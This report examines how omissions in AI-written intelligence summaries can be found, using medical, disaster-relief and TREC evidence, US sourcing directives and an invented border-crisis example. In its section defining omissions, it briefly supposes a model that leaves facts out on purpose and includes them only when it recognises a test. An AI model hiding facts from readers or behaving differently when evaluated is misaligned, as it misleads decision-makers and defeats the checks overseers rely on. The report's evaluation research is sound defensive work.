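# Checking machine-written intelligence summaries for missing content

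## Machine-written intelligence summaries and what they can leave out

An intelligence summary condenses many reports into one text that a minister or commander has time to read. These reports, together called the source reporting, may be intercepted messages, accounts from agents, diplomatic cables, or items from the press and social media. Analysts used to write all such summaries themselves. Agencies now use large language models, AI systems that produce text from written instructions, to do some of this work, and somebody then has to decide how far to trust the result.

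Checking a statement in a summary against the report it rests on is laborious but straightforward. Omitted facts are harder to find because the summary contains no statement to trace back. Most of the people who have measured omissions work in hospitals, disaster relief and legal document review, so an intelligence agency that wants to find missing facts has to borrow their methods.

### What the agencies have disclosed

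On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments (the headline conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules on sourcing and argument. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends. Ellis expects the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents.

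How independently the machine worked on that first report is less clear than the headlines suggest. Semafor describes the work as done "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, describes it as "fully autonomous". Defense One reports Ellis saying only that the agency used AI to generate a report. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a fuller version of the Defense One story, says humans would stay in the process once the AI co-workers arrive. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject or the number of sources behind it.

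Intelligence agencies were already using AI before the report. Aspen Institute (2024) describes the CIA using it for content triage, translation and transcription, and mentions the agency's OSIRIS platform. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, OSIRIS uses language models to summarize large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts question a chatbot about the summaries. The article also claims that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, though it doesn't name any. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, software identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on a small fraction of millions of intercepts. The NSA wants to use AI more widely, and *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes its cybersecurity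 chief about getting tasks that take days or weeks done "much faster".

The CIA is open about wanting to adopt AI quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. Rules for checking the output are at an earlier stage. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them.

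An unnoticed gap matters more in an intelligence summary than in most office uses of the same software. In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or walk past a missile site, so if the summary leaves something out, they usually have no other way to learn it.

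### A border crisis in 200 reports

A made-up case will help compare the methods. Two states are in a crisis over their border, and an agency holds 200 reports on it. The reports contain thousands of statements, including 20 facts that could change what the reader decides. Each of the 20 appears in only one report. A language model receives all 200 reports and writes a summary that cites 40 of them and includes 17 of the 20 facts. The other three facts are in reports the summary does not cite, and one of them is that reserve units have drawn live ammunition.

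A reader trying to tell an exercise from preparations for an attack would give that fact a lot of weight. Yet every sentence in the summary may be true and every citation correct. An editor who checked all 40 cited reports against the text would find no errors.

### Where content drops out

Some content is lost before the model starts summarising. When an NSA filter passes on only a fraction of the intercepts, the rest cannot appear in any summary of that fraction. Hospitals have had a cruder version of this problem. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on a tool that summarises patients' records at UC San Diego Health. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output combined, and 27 comments concerned that limit. One physician complained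 that it had restricted the summary to two notes. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models accept far more text, but an agency with millions of intercepts still has to choose which ones to include. In the border case, all 200 reports reached the model. If a filter had held back a 201st report, comparing the summary with the 200 would not have revealed the omission.

So a model can receive a report and not use it. The border summary leaves 160 reports uncited, which is not alarming in itself, since reports on a crisis repeat one another and many contain nothing of value. Longer input does seem to make summaries worse, though the evidence is thin. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) ran transcripts of 14 simulated consultations through ChatGPT-4 three times each. The longer the transcript, the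 smaller the share of facts that all three notes reported correctly. The correlation was borderline (P=.05), and a test of an old model on 14 short conversations is a poor guide to how a current system handles 200 reports.

A model can drop facts even from a report that it does use. A physician in the San Diego evaluation noticed that a summary did not mention a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes listed it. Which facts the model drops is partly random, so a second run of the same model on the same text would drop different ones. In the experiment by Kernberg and colleagues, 53% of the facts on the checklist were correct in all three notes on the same case, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two of them.

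The last loss comes from compression, which can keep a fact but drop the context a reader needs to interpret it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that finished intelligence normally leaves out the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered, the biases of sources, and the contingencies. People drop this kind of context too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' own notes with transcripts of the consultations and found that some tentative remarks, such as a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion", had become definite diagnoses in the notes. The border summary could go wrong in the same way if a single untested agent had reported the ammunition and the summary presented it as settled. The doubt about the agent would then be a missing fact, because it too could change the decision.

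### What counts as an omission

A key item is a fact in the source reporting that could change what the reader decides. An omission is a key item missing from the summary. Most of what a summary leaves out does not count as an omission, because any summary has to leave out some of the reporting.

Coverage is the share of key items that the summary carries:

coverage = key items in the summary ÷ key items in the source reporting

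The border summary scores 17 ÷ 20, or 85%. The score weights all key items equally, so a summary that included the ammunition report but missed a less important item instead would also score 85%.

Salience is how much a source fact deserves a place in the summary, and the key items are the most salient facts. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. It makes salience measurable by defining it as the probability that a clinician would include a given sentence's content in the summary.

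Two further numbers describe a check, meaning any procedure that flags summaries as incomplete. Its detection rate is the share of summaries with an omission that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of complete summaries that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. If 40 of 100 summaries have an omission, and a check flags 20 of those 40 and 6 of the 60 complete ones, its detection rate is 50%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and 20 of its 26 flags are right. If only 10 of 100 summaries have an omission, the same rates give 5 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so most of the flags are wrong. The detection rate also counts whole summaries rather than individual omissions. If a check flagged the border summary over one of the lesser missing items, that would count as a detection even if no one learned about the ammunition.

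A model may omit a fact accidentally because its input is limited, because it ranks facts poorly, or by chance. A deliberate omission is meant to keep the fact from the reader, and that aim may be the model's own or that of a person who trained or instructed it. Comparing the summary with its sources can expose either kind, but a model that omits facts on purpose might include them whenever it recognises a test.

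### Why every check needs two judgements

Fabrication, which researchers usually call hallucination, is the opposite error: the summary states something that the sources do not support. To look for it, a checker goes through the fixed set of claims in the summary. Lin and colleagues point out that there is no such set to verify for omissions. The checker has to go through the source reporting and decide whether each fact matters and whether the summary includes it. A missing fact counts as an omission only if it matters, because a good summary leaves out unimportant facts.

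Both answers are open to dispute. On importance, Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same medical details without written guidance. The models' agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given a written rubric and a larger set of details, reached 0.662. Importance also depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some of the omissions in San Diego arose because the same fixed prompt was used to write summaries for emergency physicians and family doctors, who look for different things in a record. An ambassador and a logistics planner would differ at least as much in what they look for in a report about the border.

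Whether a summary includes a fact is often the easier question, but vague wording can make it hard to answer. If the border summary says that reserve units "have raised their readiness", it is unclear whether that covers the live ammunition. Lin and colleagues grade each source sentence as directly stated in the summary, indirectly reflected in it or missing from it, and their system reports only the missing sentences. The vague phrase might well pass as coverage under that rule. A stricter rule would catch it but would also flag many harmless paraphrases.

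Human reviewers can also struggle to notice omissions. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, observe that a doctor who reads a machine-written note can recognise a wrong statement on the page but must recall a missing one from the consultation. The argument is sensible, but omissions may be easier to catch in practice than it implies. Fox and colleagues cite a later experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. Those physicians were checking notes on single consultations, whereas the official who reads the border summary has never seen the 200 reports and so cannot recall what is missing.

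### How often machine summaries omit things

The published figures come almost entirely from medicine, and in most of them omission is the more common error. In San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. They mentioned missing information 46 times and fabricated or erroneous information 5 times. These counts include only what busy physicians happened to mention, so they are not error rates. If anything, they should understate omissions, which are harder to notice.

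A more systematic comparison found a narrower gap between omissions and fabrications. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had physicians check GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits against the original notes. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries and fabrications in 42%. The fabrication figure is partly due to the test material, because in 15 instances the model filled in words that had been blacked out to protect patients' privacy. On the same notes, the older GPT-3.5-turbo omitted something in 50% of summaries and fabricated something in 64%. GPT-4 therefore produced about a third fewer summaries with fabrications, but only slightly fewer with omissions. Most of the errors were minor. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the omissions averaged 0.67 and the fabrications 0.42, but one omission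 concerned the activation of the hospital's stroke protocol.

Audits of AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, count errors rather than notes. Fox and colleagues put omissions at 54% to 86.3% of all errors across three such audits. The 54% comes from Biro and colleagues, who tested two commercial products on scripted consultations and found 127 errors in 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 54% of the errors for one product and 83% for the other. The 86.3% comes from Kernberg and colleagues, who scored ChatGPT-4 against a long checklist of reportable facts, and a long checklist will turn up many omissions. *One note in three* (2026), a census of three commercial scribes, found a verified failure of some kind in 31.3% of 565 notes.

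*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes an exception, a scribe that worked from video of simulated medication histories. Out of 2,160 data points, it got 36 wrong and missed 10. The task probably explains at least part of the reversal. Someone taking a medication history knows beforehand that each drug needs a name, a strength and a dose, so a missing item is easy to see, whereas no such list exists for a border crisis.

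Several of these figures describe models from 2023 and are not reliable estimates of error rates in the systems agencies are buying now. The ranking of error types by frequency has held up better than the figures themselves. Stanford University (2026) gathered physicians' feedback on 100 AI-written summaries from a hospital deployment and reported some omissions. Fabrications were rare in that deployment, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Lin and colleagues, writing in 2026, still call omission the most common failure in evaluations of medical record summaries. This is to be expected from the task. The emergency notes ran to about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries to about 235, so the model had to discard most of each note, while nothing in its instructions required it to invent anything.

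### The evidence on intelligence reporting

The closest published evidence for intelligence reporting is a literature review, which did not test omission detection. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI on publicly available intelligence and cyber threats. More than twenty of the studies name fabrication as a concern, but only one system had its fabrication rate measured end to end on this kind of material. The rate was 4%, measured under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The reviewers found no shared benchmark for comparing systems. They also found that researchers had studied collection and analysis well, but verification and reporting much less.

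If fabrication has been measured only once, even though it is easier to count than omission, the same literature is unlikely to contain a reliable figure for omissions. One may still exist, and agencies may run omission tests on classified material without publishing them. Palmieri and colleagues also show why good results on other tests are a poor substitute. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91.25%, against an average of 72.24% for human experts. When other researchers had models follow a threat analyst's actual routine of sorting open-source material, searching further and drafting a report, none of the models produced reports good enough for analysts to accept.

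## The US sourcing rules: checking a summary through its citations

US intelligence agencies had sourcing rules long before they had language models. Under these rules, writers attach references to the claims in a report. A claim with such a reference is a source-linked claim, and an editor can follow the reference to the underlying report. An agency that wants to check a machine-written summary will probably start by checking its references, since staff already know the procedure. This does little to reveal missing facts, partly because of how the rules are written.

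### What Directive 206 requires

The main rule is Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists lists its date as 22 January 2015. The directive applies to analytic products that an agency sends to outside readers. Writers must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgement, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, its date and an identifier for retrieving the document, and it should point to the most original usable source. If the border summary says that a brigade has left its barracks, the endnote should lead to the intercept rather than last week's summary of it.

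Writers must also supply source descriptors, which are short notes on what makes a source more or less believable, such as its access, motives, age or the chance of deception. If the border summary did mention the live ammunition, the writer would use a descriptor to say that the fact came from a single untested agent.

The third element is a source summary statement, which assesses the sources as a group. It covers their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgements, and where they agree or conflict. ODNI strongly encourages this statement but does not require it. In an emergency, which could easily include a border crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sourcing within 30 days.

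None of these provisions requires a writer to account for a report that supports nothing in the text, and two discourage it. One says sourcing must be sufficient for the reader "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". The other lets writers add optional references for background or further reading, each with a reason, but not solely to show the overall scope of the research. So a writer couldn't append the 160 uncited border reports just to record what the model had received. The writer could add the ammunition report as useful background, but only if someone had already noticed it.

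The source summary statement comes closest to filling the gap, because a careful writer could use it to mention that some reports conflict with the main judgement. But ODNI defines it as usually covering the sources on which a product is based, so reports the model never used fall outside that definition.

These limits are sensible when a person writes the product. A minister gains little from a list of 160 unused reports, and an editor who wonders about one of them can ask the analyst, who has presumably read it. When a machine writes the summary, possibly no person has read any of the 160.

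ODNI has since extended its citation rules to new kinds of material, but they are still rules about citation. According to Federal News Network, a December 2024 standard covers how analysts should cite open-source and commercial data, including AI-based services.

### What Directive 203 adds

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), deals with the quality of the analysis, and two of its requirements apply to omissions. Analysis should draw on all relevant information available, and products should acknowledge significant information that supports or contradicts their judgements. A border summary that called the troop movements an exercise and left out the live ammunition would break the second requirement. However, a reader would have to know about the ammunition already to notice the omission.

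The first requirement applies only to what informs the analysis, not to what appears in the summary, so an analyst can consider a report and rightly leave it out. The directive also requires agencies to identify critical information gaps, but these are things the agencies themselves do not know. The ammunition report in the border case is not such a gap, because the agency has the report even though the reader does not.

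To enforce the standards, Directive 203 requires each agency to evaluate its own products and ODNI to run periodic reviews across all the agencies and report the findings to Congress. According to Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each tradecraft standard. Most products therefore never go through an ODNI review, and a review after publication may be too late for an official who has already acted on the summary.

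ODNI has not published the grading scale, but van Gelder (2019) describes it in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*. Two raters agree on grades from poor to excellent, and a third checks their work. The scale covers the nine tradecraft standards, which include describing sources properly, explaining uncertainty and arguing logically. The duty to use all relevant information appears elsewhere in Directive 203, so it does not seem to get its own grade, but the duty to acknowledge contrary information is part of the standard on logical argument.

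Reviewers working alone do not apply the scale very consistently. Van Gelder's research group had 15 humanities postgraduates grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater and 0.61 for the average of three, where 1 is perfect agreement. Van Gelder is cautiously optimistic because ODNI also uses three people, but warns that outsiders don't know how reliable the method is on real products. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a second study of the same standards, found the ratings at least fairly reliable and concluded that training could improve agreement substantially.

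Raters could grade consistently and still miss omissions. Raters in the first study complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking by giving credit for visible signs of good practice instead of the practice itself. A rater who ticked boxes could give the border summary credit for one piece of contrary evidence without looking for evidence it left out. The invented problems also included all the necessary information in their descriptions, while a reviewer of the border summary would need to go through 200 reports to get it.

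The AI rules leave this arrangement in place. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the agencies' directive on AI, refers the problem of analytic bias back to Directive 203. How to apply Directive 203 to a language model is unsettled, and a US Air Force intelligence unit poses it as a research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The unit asks how to verify objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources, but not completeness. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article, proposes that the sourcing standards cover the data given to an AI system, the prompts and the choice of model. Covering the data would help with omissions, because a reviewer cannot work out which reports went unused without a list of what the model received.

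### Checking a claim, step by step

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through a summary sentence saying that Hurricane Harvey intensified over unusually warm water in the Gulf of Mexico and then hit Texas as a Category 5 hurricane. The checker splits the sentence into two claims, since a source may support one and contradict the other. For each claim, the checker finds the relevant passage in the sources and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Here one article supports the first claim, that the water was unusually warm, but another contradicts the second by reporting that the storm was a Category 4 when it reached land.

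An intelligence editor would also compare the degree of certainty in the summary with that in the source. If an agent heard something second-hand, according to the source descriptor, but the summary states it as fact, the claim fails even though the words match.

Suppose the border summary includes the claim that two reserve brigades have left their barracks for a scheduled exercise. It cites an intercept for the departure and a defence ministry announcement for the exercise. The editor opens both and finds that they support the claim. The other 38 cited reports support the summary too, but coverage is still 17 out of 20. The editor started each check from a sentence in the summary, and no sentence cited the ammunition report.

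None of the three missing items is in a cited report. If one were, an editor might notice the omission by accident while checking a passage a paragraph or two away.

### What citations do well

Citations are still worth keeping. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested them on GPT-4 summaries of medical notes that contained real errors. When readers hovered over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note was highlighted. Readers correctly answered 70% of the questions about the faulty content with these links, compared with 12.5% without them. They also took less time per question, 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. The study had only about 20 participants, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

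Links also let readers look beyond the summary. Some participants used them as an index to the full note, and two found passages that the summary had not covered and that they wanted explained.

Citations are more useful for finding omissions, because an agency can compare the reports a summary cites with those the model received. If it knows that the model received 200 reports and the summary cites 40, it can list the other 160 in seconds. ODNI's *Source Citations* provides part of the data format for this. It sets out a machine-readable way to record references, so that intelligence collectors can analyse how, and how often, analysts use their reporting. Combined with a record of the model's input, the same data would show which reports the summary never cites. Reviewers could then read those reports or a sample of them, as lawyers do with discarded documents.

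The list would be only as accurate as the citations. In the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, a model produced the links after the summary was finished, and experts judged 129 of 159 completely correct. A wrong link can make an unused report look used. The list of 160 would also wrongly include any report that shaped the text but wasn't cited.

### Whether readers follow the links

Readers can use a citation to catch an error only if they open it, and most people rarely do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. They were also less likely to click on an ordinary result (8% of visits, against 15% on pages without a summary) and more likely to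 stop browsing altogether.

The data are observational, so they don't prove that the summaries caused the drop. A smaller study of more motivated users, *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), found no significant difference in the number of results 30 people clicked on when they used an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. With so few people, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

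Asking people to check makes some difference. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students still hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of any system's references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were nonetheless high, mostly above 4 out of 5.

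The little evidence available on whether professionals check citations more carefully is discouraging. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about references in academic papers. Of 30 peer reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a submission of containing a fake reference. Peer reviewers are unpaid and short of time, so an intelligence editor whose job includes checking sources may well be more diligent.

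Distrust seems to be part of the reason people check citations. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations opened at least one, and those who checked more tended to trust the answers less. It is uncertain which caused which, since opening a poor citation could also lower trust. But if people check because they are suspicious, they may miss omissions. A false claim may strike an expert as odd, but an omission is less likely to arouse suspicion, because a summary can read perfectly well without the missing content, as the border summary does without the ammunition.

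### Whether links help readers notice gaps

The best evidence on this question comes from Xu and colleagues, whose team included two researchers from the US Department of Defense. They gave 18 people three sets of 60 news articles, each set with a summary and ten questions. Each set mixed two subjects, such as crime and sport. The three versions of the software had the same links between claims and evidence and differed only in how they arranged the articles. One showed a plain list, as commercial AI assistants commonly do. A second placed articles on a map according to the part of the summary they related to, and a third grouped articles with similar content.

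People answered an average of 6.33 out of 10 questions correctly with the plain list and 8.61 with either map. The difference was largest on a question about which topics the articles discussed, where the maps raised the share of correct answers by 72 and 78 percentage points. People who had full links but only a list to look through were therefore poor at seeing what the collection contained, which they would need to know to notice missing content. Because every version had links, the experiment does not show how much the links contributed.

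Xu and colleagues also give an example of a gap on the map, using a summary of 30 business and 30 science articles. The summary's sentences clustered around the business articles, and almost none were near a group of 26 articles on dark matter and hypersonic engines, so a reader could see at a glance that the summary had left out a whole subject.

The border omissions are much smaller. The ammunition report would probably appear among other reports on reserve units, several of which the summary cites, so that part of the map would look well covered. People in the experiment did not have to find one missing fact. The closest question to coverage was whether the summary discussed one topic more than others, and on that question the maps raised people's confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

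### An early test with intelligence analysts

SmartBook, a research system built to draft situation reports from news about the war in Ukraine, shows how a text can be almost fully cited and still incomplete (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, *SMARTBOOK*, 2023). The system generated strategic questions, picked the five most relevant passages for each one and had a language model write a summary with citations. An experienced intelligence analyst then edited 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards.

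The researchers report in their abstract that the analyst removed under 2.5% of the text. The exact figure was 2.3%, and insertions came to 49.6%. In a summary about Russian drones, for example, the analyst added that the drones were cheap enough to use in large numbers and could strike far behind the front line. Only 15% of the summaries needed no changes.

Some of the insertions were the analyst's own conclusions or explanations of terms, so they don't measure omissions. A second exercise gives a better measure. The analyst sorted the faults in the edited summaries with the source passages at hand. The main fault was incompleteness, where a summary left out important information from the passages, and it affected more than half of the edited summaries. Inaccurate information accounted for 18.6%. Yet 97% of the sentences in SmartBook's summaries had a citation.

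Many of the citations were also poor. By an automated measure, the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences. Current models would very likely do better on both counts, and the findings rest on one analyst's judgement. But the analyst compared each summary with only the five passages that the system had selected. If an important article was not among them, the exercise would not have counted it as an omission.

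Ten intelligence analysts who tried SmartBook checked its sources closely at first and less as they came to trust it. Two said their trust depended on how much harm a mistake could do. If analysts behave this way with a system that rarely makes false statements but often leaves things out, its accuracy will lead them to stop checking the sources.

### Starting from the reports

Checking in the opposite direction avoids the basic weakness of citations. In a reverse check, every source report gets an entry that says where the summary used it or why the summary left it out. For the border crisis, four of the 200 entries might look like this:

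| Report | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12 | Used in the second sentence: brigade has left its barracks |
| 57 | Left out: repeats report 12 |
| 103 | Left out: concerns grain prices |
| 168 | Left out: routine supplies for reserve units |

Report 168 is the one about live ammunition. Its omission is now recorded on its own line, where an editor can question it, and one who knows the region might well want to see what the "routine supplies" were. The record also makes it possible to tell reports judged unimportant from reports the model never processed, which would have no entry.

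Parts of this already exist in software. Kambhamettu and colleagues built an interface in which a reader can hold down a key to highlight every source passage linked to the summary. The unhighlighted text is roughly what the summary left out. This is practical for a 300-word medical note, but a written record is easier to scan when there are 200 reports.

Directive 206 would probably keep such a record out of the finished product, because the record's purpose is to show the scope of the research. But the directive does not prohibit an agency from keeping it as a working file for editors.

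The time needed depends on how far the editor trusts the entries. At 25 words each, 200 entries come to 5,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading. Opening all 160 unused reports for two minutes each would take more than five hours. The experts who validated summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes for each short note. At that pace, a rigorous check of the 160 reports would take between 27 and 67 hours. Few agencies could spend that long on a daily summary, though they might for an assessment that could start a war.

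The quick version has a serious weakness if the summarising model writes the entries, because the misjudgement that led it to drop the ammunition report may also lead it to give a harmless-sounding reason. If the entry for report 168 had read "repeats report 12", most editors would have passed over it. A second model could write the entries independently, but it may misjudge importance too.

Entries for whole reports also don't show when the summary uses a report but omits some of its facts. If the ammunition had been mentioned in the last paragraph of report 12 and the summary had left it out, the entry would still be correctly marked "used". Reviewers would need an entry for each statement to catch the omission, and the 200 reports contain thousands of statements.

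## Disaster situation reports: scoring a summary against expected content

An editor cannot write an entry for every statement in 200 reports. It is quicker to list what a good summary should contain and check for each item. Researchers have compared summarising systems this way for more than twenty years. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) applies the method to disaster situation reports, which tell relief agencies what has happened and what people need. The resulting score is clear, but it depends heavily on who wrote the list and who did the marking.

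### From a checklist to a score

The marker checks whether the summary contains each entry on the list. An entry scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if absent, and the coverage score is the average. The border summary still scores 17/20, or 0.85. A vague mention of the ammunition would add half a point and raise the score to 0.875.

This average treats the ammunition report like any minor item, and giving important items more weight helps only a little. Suppose that five of the 20 items, including the ammunition report, are critical and count three times as much as the other fifteen, for a maximum of 30. A summary that omits the ammunition report and two minor items scores 25/30, or 0.83, while one that omits three minor items scores 27/30, or 0.90. That difference of 0.07 is small, given that the ammunition report might distinguish an exercise from an attack.

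Scoring the critical items separately works better, because the two summaries then get 4/5 and 5/5. An agency could also hold back any summary that lacks a critical item, whatever its average score. For an editor checking one summary, a list of the missing items is more useful than any score. But someone has to know beforehand that the ammunition belongs on the list of expected items and that it is critical.

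### Letting several summaries set the weights

Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed a way to set the weights without asking anyone what is important. In their pyramid method, several people summarise the same documents. Annotators then break the summaries into units of meaning no longer than a clause and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. Of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused and three gave 1991 as the date of the indictment, so these units have weights of 4 and 3. Usually only a few units appear in every summary and many appear in just one, so the units form a pyramid when stacked by weight.

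The score for a new summary is:

pyramid score = total weight of its units ÷ highest total weight possible with that number of units

If a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3, the best possible four-unit summary has a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11, so it scores 11/14, or 0.79.

The denominator depends on the length of the summary, so the score measures how well the writer chose content for that length. A one-sentence summary with one top-weighted unit would score a perfect 1. An agency looking for omissions should divide by the total weight of the list, as in the border calculation above.

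The method also needs several reference summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles and tested how the scores changed as they added references. With one reference, the comparison between two summaries was wrong in some way 35% of the time. With five, the error rate fell to 10%. With four or more, the method never ranked the worse summary above the better one. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references but only 0.52 against nine. The larger set showed that the summary lacked four widely reported facts, including the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific.

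Five analysts could read the 200 border reports for a one-off test of a summarising system, but not for every daily summary. A more basic problem is that the weights measure how many analysts agree. If only one of the five noticed the ammunition, it would get a weight of 1 and rank among the least important facts. That may be acceptable for news, where most readers recognise the main points, but in intelligence the most important fact is sometimes one that most people overlook.

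Other ways to build the list need less reading. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which the NSA founded with North Carolina State University, tried using what intelligence analysts remember of a text a day after reading it. Its feasibility study, *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025), found that the memories were comparable to automatic summaries but that the method probably needs changes before it is used. A second model can write a fact list from the sources, as researchers have tried with medical notes. A system can also learn from past summaries which content to expect.

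### Public evaluations of machine-written reports

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of coverage at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). TREC calls the expected facts "nuggets" and divides them into "vital" ones, which a good answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which are useful but not essential. A marker decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The strict vital score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, so it works like the separate score for critical items.

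One TREC task is quite close to intelligence work. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that wrote English reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request described who wanted the report and why. NIST's assessors noted useful facts from the articles and turned them into questions with answers, averaging 16 per request. They also checked which questions each machine-written report addressed. A fact counted only if its cited source supported the sentence.

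The best report-writing system, from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences team, covered only about 23% of the expected facts, as marked by humans. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that accurate citation is quickly becoming a solved problem but coverage still needs work. The missing 77% or so overstates how much the system dropped from material it had read. The systems had to search about four million articles, so they may never have found some of the facts, and the limit of 2,000 characters left little room for 16 answers.

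Scores from 2026 are much higher, though the tasks differ. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives official results for a task in which systems searched a collection of web documents and wrote reports of up to 1,024 words. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of a weaker system on the same task. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did all the marking. The table shows the share of vital items that the reports fully covered.

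| Who wrote the list | Topics | Best score | Median score | DM-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from their own sense of a good answer | 17 | 0.892 | 0.716 | 0.536 |
| People, from documents | 25 | 0.729 | 0.488 | 0.461 |
| A model, from documents | the same 25 | 0.666 | 0.155 | 0.077 |

The last two rows are for the same DM-Lab reports, which covered 46% of the vital facts on the human list and 8% of those on the machine list. A likely reason is that models write longer and more detailed lists. In a trial run for the multilingual task, models turned the assessors' highlighted passages into an average of 146 questions per request, about nine times as many as the assessors later wrote themselves. An agency can therefore learn very little from a contractor's claim of 90% coverage unless it also sees the list.

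### Lenient markers

A summary's score also depends on who or what marks it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a top strict vital score of 0.39 when NIST's assessors did the marking. When GPT-4.1 marked the same system against the same list, the score was 0.48. This difference of 0.09 is larger than the 0.07 between the two weighted border scores. In the multilingual task, an automatic marker built on Llama 3 gave one of the best systems 0.498, while people gave it 0.227, partly because the software also accepted more citations as supporting the text.

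A similar bias appears in data from 2024. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) reports that a model that linked facts to documents had a recall of about 90% but a precision of about 69% compared with human assessment, so about three in ten of its links were wrong by human standards. False links are the more harmful error in omission checks, because crediting a summary with an absent fact hides the omission. These were older models, and the 2026 results don't show whether newer ones are stricter, since no person repeated GPT-6.1 Sol's marking.

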